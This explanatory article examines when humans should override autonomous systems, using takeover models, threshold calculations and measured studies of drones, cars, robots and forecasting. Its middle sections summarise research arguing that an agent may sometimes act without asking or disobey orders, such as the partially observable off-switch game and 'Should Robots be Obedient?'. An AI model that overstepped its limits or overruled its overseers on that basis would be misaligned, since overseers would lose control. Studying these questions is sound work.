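# When should a human override an autonomous system? Informed intervention and human-AI team performance

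## What does it mean to monitor an autonomous system and override it?

When a person supervises an autonomous system, the machine carries out a task by itself while the person watches, ready to stop it, correct it or take over. Drivers do this with cars that steer themselves, factory operators with robots that sometimes get stuck, and programmers with AI systems that edit code. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

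The supervisor is the person who watches, and the agent is the system that acts. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that changes what the agent does, such as giving a coding agent a fact it lacked. An override is an intervention that replaces the agent's decision with the supervisor's, as when a car is about to change lanes and the driver keeps it in its lane. If the driver then steers for the next mile, the override is also a takeover.

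### The agent acts unless someone stops it

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) formally model human supervision of an agent in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is its current situation. For a car, this could be its lane, its speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. The agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state and that developers usually train rather than write by hand. The supervisor sees the state and either lets the agent's action go ahead or takes over. A takeover incurs a penalty *c* and lasts for *h* steps, during which the supervisor chooses the actions using their own policy.

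Every step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Team performance is the sum of those rewards, whoever was acting, minus a penalty *c* for each takeover. This penalty stands for different things in different jobs. Gaube and colleagues list mental effort, time, money, delay, and the risk that the intervention itself does harm.

The supervisor in this set-up is not necessarily better than the agent. The agent may be weak because it learned from limited data, and the person may be weak because the problem is complicated or because they can see only part of it. Both may also perform well by their own standards but have different goals, since it is hard to write down a reward that matches what people prefer. Menkes and colleagues simplify the problem considerably by holding both policies fixed, so their supervisor neither tires nor improves with practice. One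 could compute the best rule for taking over if every quantity were known, but most of the difficulty arises because the supervisor rarely knows the agent's policy in practice.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, worked on remotely operated vehicles for undersea work at depths that were dangerous or impossible for divers. Steering every movement of a mechanical arm from the surface was slow and clumsy, and a fully independent robot was not yet feasible. His compromise, which he called supervisory control, was to let a computer on the vehicle handle short stretches of the task while a person planned, watched and occasionally stepped in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might divide such work in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

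This research produced a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it must tell the person afterwards, while at level 10 it ignores the person.

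Later researchers refined the scale and applied it in other fields. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated the functions that a designer might automate, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action, so that one machine can rate high on the scale for sensing and low for deciding. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of AI agents that companies build for their own use, traces the scale's lineage through the SAE levels of driving automation to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

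The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records the complaint that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable, along with the reply that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers measure how each division of labour affects the people in it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) raises a narrower objection that matters more for overrides, which is that the ten levels don't specify how a supervisor should decide when to step in and when to back off. That seems right, because a level only fixes who is allowed to act. Two drivers with the same car and the same permission to grab the wheel can use that permission very differently.

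### Advice, approval and monitoring

Advice, approval and monitoring are easy to confuse because the same person, machine and task can appear in all three. Under advice, the machine recommends and the person makes every decision. Under approval, the machine proposes an action and waits for consent. Under monitoring, the machine acts unless the person intervenes.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) included all three in one experiment. Forty-one participants ran simulated reconnaissance missions with four drones, which photographed soldiers who had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the manual condition, the drones found the soldiers and the participant did all the labelling. In the advice condition, a message gave the drone's classification of the target, but the participant still had to choose a label. In the consent condition, the drone's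 label was already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone applied its label, and the participant could change it afterwards. The recognition task was the same throughout, but the conditions differed in what happened if the participant did nothing. Under consent the photograph stayed in a queue, and under veto the drone's label stood.

Aviation researchers call approval "management by consent" and monitoring "management by exception". The second phrase comes from business. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, the American theorist of factory management, advised giving managers only summaries in which an assistant had already marked the unusual cases. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as their reason. They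 moved toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks before each action. Newer users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. These rates don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

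The distinctions are less clear in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve whatever appears, and a person who clicks "yes" every time is in effect a monitor who has stopped looking. People who are allowed to watch a system also can't always take over from it. On their scale, a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it messages, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch.

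### What carries over from research on advice

Much of the evidence on how people work with AI comes from studies of advice, where a participant sees a case and a recommendation and gives an answer. Some of it should also apply to supervising an autonomous system. Once a supervisor is looking at a particular decision, judging whether to trust it is much like judging whether to take advice. Both depend on knowing what kinds of case the machine gets wrong. Menkes and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which people with an accurate picture of an AI's errors worked better with it, and there is no obvious reason why this would change when the AI acts by default.

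A monitor must first notice that there is a decision to make. Gaube and colleagues say successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the person detects them and interprets them correctly. Experiments on AI advice remove most of the need for detection by showing participants each case and asking them a question. A driver on a highway gets no such prompt, and the National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their gaze. It adds that making a system more transparent helps only once the person is paying attention to it. An explanation that improved answers in an advice study could therefore do nothing for a driver who is looking at the scenery and has lost track of the system (the "out-of-the-loop problem"). Even an attentive driver may have no time to read the explanation,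 which is why Menkes and colleagues doubt that explaining each state as it arises is workable.

If people fail to catch a machine's errors even when an experimenter puts each case in front of them, they will probably not do better when they have to find the cases themselves. Success in these advice experiments is weaker evidence that people can monitor a system, because the experiments don't test whether people would notice the cases on their own.

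### Four outcomes

At any moment, the supervisor either steps in or does not, and stepping in either would or would not improve the result after accounting for its drawbacks. That gives four possibilities.

| | Stepping in would improve the result | The agent would do at least as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor steps in | Good intervention | Needless intervention |
| Supervisor holds back | Missed intervention | Rightly leaving the agent alone |

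The columns are harder to fill in than they look because they compare what happened with something that did not happen. An agent's mistake is not enough to justify an override. Menkes and colleagues describe a self-driving car that wanders between lanes on an empty road. This is bad driving, but it affects neither safety nor arrival time, so the driver is right to leave the car alone. Trouble in the surroundings is not enough either. Dekker and Woods use "anomaly" for a disturbance in the process, such as two aircraft on converging paths, and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the disturbance well or soon will not be. Only an exception is a reason to step in. Sometimes the agent is struggling but the supervisor would do worse. Feng and colleagues describe information so complex that a user who gets involved introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

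The table has the same structure as one in signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a faint signal from noise, where the four cells are hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply that theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. A supervisor gathers uncertain evidence and acts when there is enough of it. Requiring less evidence reduces missed interventions but produces more needless ones, and requiring more does the reverse. Advice to "be more vigilant" tends to hide this trade-off. To reduce both errors at once, the supervisor needs better evidence or a better understanding of it.

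### A car that drives badly in one lane

Menkes and colleagues built a simulated car to test whether people can learn when to take control from selected clips of its driving. The car drives on a four-lane highway. In three lanes it follows a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it switches to a crude one that repeats a single action, either accelerating or slowing down.

The leftmost lane is a region, meaning a set of similar states. The car's competence (how well it performs in a given region) is high in three regions and low in this one. An average hides that difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car handles 99 percent of manoeuvres correctly in the good lanes and 60 percent in the leftmost, where one manoeuvre in ten takes place. It then handles 95.1 percent correctly overall. Suppose also that the driver handles 97 percent correctly in any lane.

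| Who drives | Manoeuvres handled correctly |
|---|---|
| The car, always | 95.1% |
| The driver, always | 97.0% |
| The driver for a random tenth of manoeuvres | 95.3% |
| The driver in the leftmost lane only | 98.8% |

A driver who knows only the averages would conclude that the car is slightly worse than a person and switch it off, even in the three lanes where it drives better. The last two rows have the same number of takeovers, and nearly all the benefit depends on where those takeovers happen.

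The last row is also an example of complementarity, because the pair does better than either the driver or the car alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it as the most demanding aim of oversight, above taking over when a system fails and catching its errors. Takeovers have drawbacks that can cancel this advantage. In 100 manoeuvres, the driver takes over ten times and the pair gets 1.8 more right than a driver who does everything by hand. The advantage therefore disappears if each takeover is more than about a fifth as bad as a botched manoeuvre.

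### Early, late, and how much

Interventions vary in timing and size, which the four-cell table does not show. Dekker and Woods found that decisions about when to intervene and how much were hard to separate. They asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through incidents in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, with rush-hour traffic approaching.

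One controller wanted to put all the incoming aircraft under direct control at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Controlling only the nearest aircraft looked more manageable, until someone asked what the uncontrolled ones behind them would do. A general warning to pilots was no better, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was heading. The group finally left the matter to the pilots, who might see the aircraft better on their own displays. An early intervention had to cover many aircraft, because it was not yet clear which were in danger. By the time that was clear, there would be time for only a few drastic instructions. A discussion among six people looking at a static radar picture cannot establish how often this happens, but the problem is not specific to aircraft.

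Intervening early also interferes with learning. Dekker and Woods point out that an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed, because the anticipated problem doesn't occur either way. They expected controllers to step in early after a close call, then gradually later until the next one. Similarly, a driver of the four-lane car who always takes the wheel before the car reaches the leftmost lane never finds out what it would have done there.

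## When does an override improve the outcome?

An override improves the outcome if the supervisor's actions, and the agent's actions after it regains control, lead to a better result than the agent would have reached alone. The improvement must also outweigh the drawbacks of stepping in.

Suppose a car is driving itself and can expect 90 more points of reward on its trip if nobody touches the wheel. The driver could take over for three steps, earn 6 points in that time, and hand the car back in a position from which it can expect another 88. If a takeover costs 2 points, the total is 6 + 88 − 2 = 92, so the driver should take over. Now suppose the driver would have to hand the car back in a lane where it drives badly, and it could expect only 82 points from there. The total falls to 86, and the driver should leave the car alone, however well they would drive during those three steps. (These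 numbers are invented.)

In general, the supervisor should take over in state *s* if

H(s) + γ^h · E[V(s′)] − c > V(s)

V(s) is the expected total reward if the agent stays in charge from state *s* onwards. H(s) is the expected reward during *h* steps of human control, *s′* is the state in which the supervisor hands back control, and E is the average over the possible states *s′*. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the example above used γ = 1. V appears on both sides, so the agent's competence matters both where the supervisor takes over and where they hand back control.

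*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) derives the reverse of this rule, for an AI that corrects a human chess player. If the AI may intervene only once in a game, it should choose the move that gives the best result when the same human plays the rest of the game. A grandmaster's move could therefore be a poor correction for someone who can't follow it up. The AI should intervene at the position where a correction gains the most, but it has to decide before the later positions occur. Drivers have the same difficulty. The inequality compares taking over now with never taking over, so a takeover may satisfy it even when waiting ten seconds would be better.

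### Two models with the same name

Menkes and colleagues place this choice inside a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that involves one decision after another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Their "termination Markov decision process" has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S, A | The possible states and the possible actions |
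| R | The reward for each action in each state |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action |
| ρ | The probability of each starting state |
| γ | The discount on later rewards |
| c | The cost of a takeover |
| h | The number of steps a takeover lasts |
| π(human), π(agent) | The supervisor's policy and the agent's policy |

The first five rows describe any Markov decision process, and the last three are specific to takeovers. The fixed length *h* is a simplification, because real drivers can hold the wheel for as long as they like.

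Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, had earlier used the same name for a model in which the agent does the adapting. An observer keeps a running total, C, of costs that the agent can't see. Bad behaviour adds to the total and good behaviour can reduce it. At each step, the observer stops the agent with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where *b* sets how tolerant the observer is. If *b* is 4, the chance of a stop is about 2 percent per step while C is 0, 27 percent when C reaches 3, and 73 percent when it reaches 5. A passenger like this might put up with one harsh brake but not with five.

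This model addresses how an agent should behave when an observer may stop it for reasons it doesn't know. The agent estimates the hidden costs from both the stops and all the steps at which the observer let it continue. The model can't be used to determine when a supervisor should stop the agent. A stop ends the episode, nobody takes over, and the agent receives no further reward. Since rewards are never negative, stopping can only lower the total.

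Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game in which the agent earned rewards by overtaking. Five people marked the points in recorded drives where they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on their 512 stops then simulated the passenger. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the stops scored 4.9, and the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for each stop scored 7.4. Three versions of the new method, which estimated the hidden costs, scored between 7.7 and 11.8. The agent adapts to whatever bothers its passengers, and the researchers warn that it could learn mistaken or biased preferences.

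In Menkes and colleagues' model, the best moment to take over depends only on the current state, but real supervisors seem to pay attention to history, as the observer described by Tennenholtz and colleagues does. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. When people stepped in, the robot's next action was about as good as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or gone backwards. Waiting for a stall makes sense if single actions are hard to judge and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, which may be true of a robot that keeps fumbling with an object but not of a car drifting towards a barrier.

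### Takeovers as "options"

Menkes and colleagues suggest finding the best rule for taking over by treating a takeover as an "option", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action that can last several steps, such as opening a door, with a set of states where it can begin, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a condition for stopping. A takeover can begin wherever the supervisor can reach the controls, follows the supervisor's own policy, and stops after *h* steps.

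Whenever the agent is in charge, the supervisor then has two choices. If W(s) is the value of state *s* under the best possible rule, the choices are worth:

- A(s) + γ · E[W(next state)] for letting the agent take one more step, where A(s) is the reward to expect from that step
- H(s) − c + γ^h · E[W(s′)] for taking over for *h* steps

W(s) is the larger of the two. Unlike the simple inequality, this version compares taking over now with taking over later, because W includes every later chance to take over. A computer can solve it by starting with a guess for W in every state, calculating both lines, keeping the larger result, and repeating until the values barely change.

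Sutton and colleagues also show that interrupting an option before it is finished can improve the outcome. If a driver is halfway through a takeover and handing back the wheel is now worth more than continuing, they should hand it back. A driver who can hand back early will do at least as well as one who must always drive for *h* steps.

For each state where an option might start, the planner needs to predict how much reward the option will bring and where it will end. Supervisors may be able to predict this fairly well for their own driving, but they also need to know what the agent is about to do and what it will do after it gets control back. Since supervisors rarely know the agent's policy, Menkes and colleagues leave the calculation to later research and try to teach people the policy through examples.

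A small calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates the value of this knowledge. Suppose a driver has never seen their car handle a roundabout. Taking over gains 10 points if the car is bad at roundabouts and loses 4 points if it is good at them, and the driver thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is bad. Taking over every time gains 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points on average, which is hardly better than never taking over. An equally skilled driver who knew which kind of car they had would take over only in the bad one, for an average gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

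### Rescues and needless takeovers

A cruder calculation needs only six numbers. It is an illustration rather than a published model, and it assumes that the supervisor has one chance to step in during each run of a task, or episode.

- *p* is the chance that the agent is about to fail.
- *d* is the chance that the supervisor steps in when it is.
- *f* is the chance that the supervisor steps in when it isn't.
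- *q* is the chance that a takeover rescues a failing task.
- *r* is the chance that a needless takeover causes a failure.
- *k* is the cost of each takeover, measured in failures.

The number of failures avoided per episode is then

p·d·q − (1 − p)·f·r

minus *k* for each takeover.

Let *d* be 0.6, *f* 0.1, *q* 0.8, *r* 0.1 and *k* zero, and suppose the agent fails 5 percent of the time. In 10,000 episodes, it is about to fail 500 times. The supervisor steps in for 300 of those and rescues 240. In the other 9,500 episodes, the supervisor steps in unnecessarily 950 times and causes 95 failures. The net result is 145 fewer failures, or a gain of 0.0145 per episode.

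Suppose the same supervisor oversees a better agent, which fails only 1 percent of the time. In 10,000 episodes, the agent is about to fail 100 times, and the supervisor steps in on 60 of those and prevents 48 failures. But there are now 9,900 episodes in which nothing is wrong, and the supervisor interrupts 990 of them and causes 99 failures.

| Agent's failure rate (*p*) | Needless takeover rate (*f*) | Rescues per 10,000 | Failures caused per 10,000 | Net gain per episode |
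|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 240 | 95 | +0.0145 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 48 | 99 | −0.0051 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 48 | 20 | +0.0028 |

The break-even point is an agent failure rate of about 2 percent. Below that, this supervisor does more harm than good, even though they are as skilled and attentive as before. Improving the agent can therefore make supervision harmful unless the supervisor also changes.

One remedy, shown in the last row, is to cut needless takeovers from 10 percent to 2 percent. That row assumes the supervisor still catches 60 percent of failures, which is hard to achieve through caution alone. Under the standard version of signal detection theory, a supervisor who reached 2 percent just by demanding more evidence would catch only about 30 percent of failures. They would rescue 24 tasks and ruin 20, losing almost all of the gain.

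### How likely must a failure be?

The same quantities give a rule for a single moment. Suppose the supervisor thinks the agent will fail with probability *x*. Stepping in prevents a failure with probability *x·q*, causes one with probability *(1 − x)·r*, and costs *k*. It is worth doing if *x·q* is greater than *(1 − x)·r + k*, which rearranges to

x > (r + k) / (q + r)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11 percent. If each takeover is itself a twentieth as bad as a failure, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. The supervisor should therefore step in well before failure is more likely than not, but not at the slightest doubt. The 5 percent agent was about to fail in 300 of the supervisor's 1,250 takeovers, or 24 percent, which is well above the threshold. The 1 percent agent was about to fail in 60 of 1,050, or less than 6 percent, which is below it.

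Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds the threshold at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). If the benefit of a takeover is *q − k* and the harm is *r + k*, the two formulas are identical. In human-factors research, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses a similar calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur.

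The rule also explains the four-lane car example from the previous section. The driver there handled 97 percent of manoeuvres correctly, so *q* is 0.97 and *r* is 0.03 if the driver's mistakes are unrelated to the car's. With no penalty for takeovers, the threshold is 3 percent. The car fails 1 percent of the time in the good lanes and 40 percent of the time in the leftmost one, so the driver should take over only in the leftmost lane. The car's average failure rate of 4.9 percent is also above the threshold, so a driver who knew only the average would take over in every lane.

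This arithmetic counts all failures equally, but a needless takeover might cause only a delay, while a missed one could kill someone. If a failure caused by the supervisor is a tenth as bad as one they prevent, *r* effectively drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the threshold falls from 11 percent to just over 1 percent. This is a good reason to be quick with an emergency stop when stopping is safe and causes little disruption. The reason is weaker for a car on a busy highway, where stopping suddenly is dangerous.

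A threshold for overriding should also account for the chance that the attempt fails. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a drone descending to a target height under either human or automatic control. The simulated human got it there faster but at greater cost. In their model, an attempted override incurs a switching cost whether or not it takes effect. The human should therefore attempt one only if the advantage of human control exceeds the switching cost divided by the probability that the override takes effect. If that probability drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the required advantage more than doubles.

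| Rule | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Automatic control always | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The last rule did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rule switched only about half as often as the best one. Bad timing seems more likely. In their model, the penalty for switching grows as the drone gets further off target, and a large error doesn't mean a human would correct it with a lower penalty. The study was a simulation with no human participants, and it gave the best rule the exact probability of an override at each step, which a real system would have to estimate.

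### The off-switch game

An agent that can ask for approval also has to weigh what the human knows against the mistakes the human might make. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose goal is to benefit a human but which is unsure what the human wants. The agent is considering an action worth U to the human, where U could be positive or negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

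Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is perfectly rational in this sense, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

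Human error changes this. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, and it beats acting alone only if *e* is less than one third. The gain from waiting has the same form as the supervisor's balance:

0.2 × (1 − e) × 20 − 0.8 × e × 10

The first part is the harm the human prevents by blocking a bad action, and the second is the benefit lost by blocking a good one.

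Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the agent's best alternative is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the real value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the agent is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when the agent is already confident that one choice is much better and the human is likely to overrule that choice anyway. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can identify the right action and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic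 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

The original game also places no penalty on using human attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty for asking and another for overseeing. A question that leads to a correction is worth the value of that correction minus both penalties. If the human approves the action unchanged, the penalties are the question's only effect on the payoff. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the choice to tasks with many steps, where the agent can learn when to ask and the human can learn when to check.

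### When the human sees only part of the situation

The human in the off-switch game is assumed to know everything the agent knows, but real supervisors often don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a well-meaning agent may then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the human is perfectly rational.

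In their example, an agent wants to run code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent can do better by running older code without asking and asking only about newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Always asking is worse because the human can't see the code and so blocks older code that would have worked on version 1.0.

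The agent would do better to share what it knows than to ask less often. If it could tell the human which type of code it had, the human would approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. This is better than either of the other arrangements, and the human makes every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by leaving the decision to a rational human. Giving the human more information, but not all of it, has less predictable effects, and in some of their examples it makes it best for the agent to defer less often.

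### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who gives a robot a series of orders, which the robot may follow or ignore. The paper defines the "autonomy advantage" as the robot's average extra reward compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the human's own decisions.

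A robot can do better by using a human's orders as evidence of what the human wants than by always obeying them. Any one order may be a mistake, but a long series reveals the person's preferences, and the robot can then ignore an order that doesn't fit them. Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by not always obeying, although it also takes longer to learn the human's preferences.

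The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than they would have by always obeying. A robot with a faulty model may use that model to decide that the human is wrong.

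Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard in which the robot starts by obeying every order while recording what it would have done otherwise. One type of learning robot should almost always agree with a person's first order, so frequent disagreement at that point suggests that its model is missing something and that it should keep obeying. In simulations with ten initial orders, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

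## Do human overrides help when they are measured?

Overrides can do harm even when most of them end well. Suppose a supervisor steps in 100 times and 95 of those episodes end well. If the agent would have managed 97 of them by itself, the supervisor made the results worse. Nobody can observe the 97, because an override prevents whatever the agent would have done next. After a missed intervention, we can see that the agent failed but not whether the supervisor would have rescued it.

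Demand forecasting is one of a few jobs in which an override can be compared with the number it replaced. In many companies, software forecasts the demand for each product, a planner may adjust the forecast, and later sales show which figure was closer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 such forecasts. Planners adjusted them to allow for exceptional circumstances, using knowledge of the market that the software lacked. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, so this knowledge seems to have been most useful when it pointed to lower sales. Upward adjustments also went in the wrong direction more often, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

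### Finding out what the agent would have done

When an operator steers a robot around a ditch, researchers can't observe what the robot would have done on its own. To measure whether the override helped, they have to estimate that outcome.

| Method | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | The same task with and without a supervisor | The runs also differ by luck, and the supervisor may learn from one to the next |
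| Simulation | One run, continued both with and without the override | The result is only as good as the simulator |
| Random blocking | Overrides that take effect and overrides that a computer blocks at random | Blocking has to be safe, which rules out a driver's brakes |
| Quasi-experiment | Similar cases that happen to reach different supervisors | The estimate needs assumptions about outcomes nobody saw |

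Paired runs measure a supervisor's total effect, with good and bad overrides combined. Simulation and random blocking can isolate the effect of a single override or one kind of override.

### Search-and-rescue robots with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) used paired runs. The robots came from one of the top teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition where robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors.

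The researchers first examined the logs of four hour-long runs in a cave. Operators had steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, and two of the 16 finds resulted from an operator sending robots somewhere new. This suggested that the robots might manage alone, but none of the logged runs was unassisted, so there was nothing to compare.

The team then ran 12 half-hour missions, in six pairs, at a test site in Brisbane. In each pair, an expert operator first supervised three or four robots and could intervene at any time. The same operator then watched the robots search the same course on their own, while staff on the course stood ready to stop any robot about to cause damage. Each course contained 16 items. The operator checked the robots' detections in both conditions because the detection software raised many false alarms.

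| Missions | Course | Items found with an operator | Items found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, apparently because they counted two items that came in after time ran out in mission 8.

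The operators never did worse than the robots alone, but seven of the 11 extra items came from a single pair of missions. A new obstacle had created a narrow gap. The operator in mission 5 got the robots past it, but in mission 6 the robots were alone and failed to get far beyond it. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 items with an operator and 72 without. An operator helped a great deal at one difficult spot and not much elsewhere, although six pairs are too few to estimate how common such spots are.

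The run order may have helped the robots' score, because the operator always went first and already knew the course when checking the robots' detections in the second run. But operators could correct a mislabelled or misplaced item only in the run they controlled. One operator said this earned at least one point, so part of the operators' lead may reflect better reporting rather than better overrides. Both operators had about 100 hours of experience with the system, and people with less might have done worse.

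Intervening also took up the operators' attention. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when supervising, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could only watch, and then took longer to submit it. Both runs in the last pair ended with all 16 items found, but the robots finished about four minutes sooner on their own.

In interviews, the operators said that during an earlier cave run they had taken control because they lacked confidence in the robots, and that the takeover made the robots roll over and damaged them. After mission 8, an operator thought that taking over at a doorway would probably have caused more damage than letting the robot get through on its own. The same operator had expected the robots' choice of paths to leave them short of time, but the robots covered the ground quickly. Another admitted that a bad mood had made them want to intervene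 more. The rule against intervening may also have done harm in some cases. One operator would have moved a robot away from the grass where it later fell, but wasn't sure this would have helped.

Both operators ended up more inclined to leave the robots alone, and one suggested showing new operators a fully autonomous run before they start. That would let them see how the robots perform without help, which a supervisor who always steps in early never sees. The study didn't test whether this training leads operators to intervene at better moments.

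### Novices stepped in earlier

The mission scores don't show which interventions earned the extra items. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) isolated single interventions. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, each with a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

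All participants saw the same recorded run until they stepped in. The session then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover after that intervention. They compared this with its progress if nobody stepped in.

| Group | People | When they stepped in | Ground covered, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
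| Novice | 11 | Earliest | No significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Closer to the planned failure | More | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Closer to the planned failure | More | 6.8 |

Novices' interventions did no better on average than leaving the robot alone, yet among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices were as confident as the experienced group. Experienced participants waited longer for the robot to recover on its own, but one still thought afterwards that even more time would have made an intervention unnecessary.

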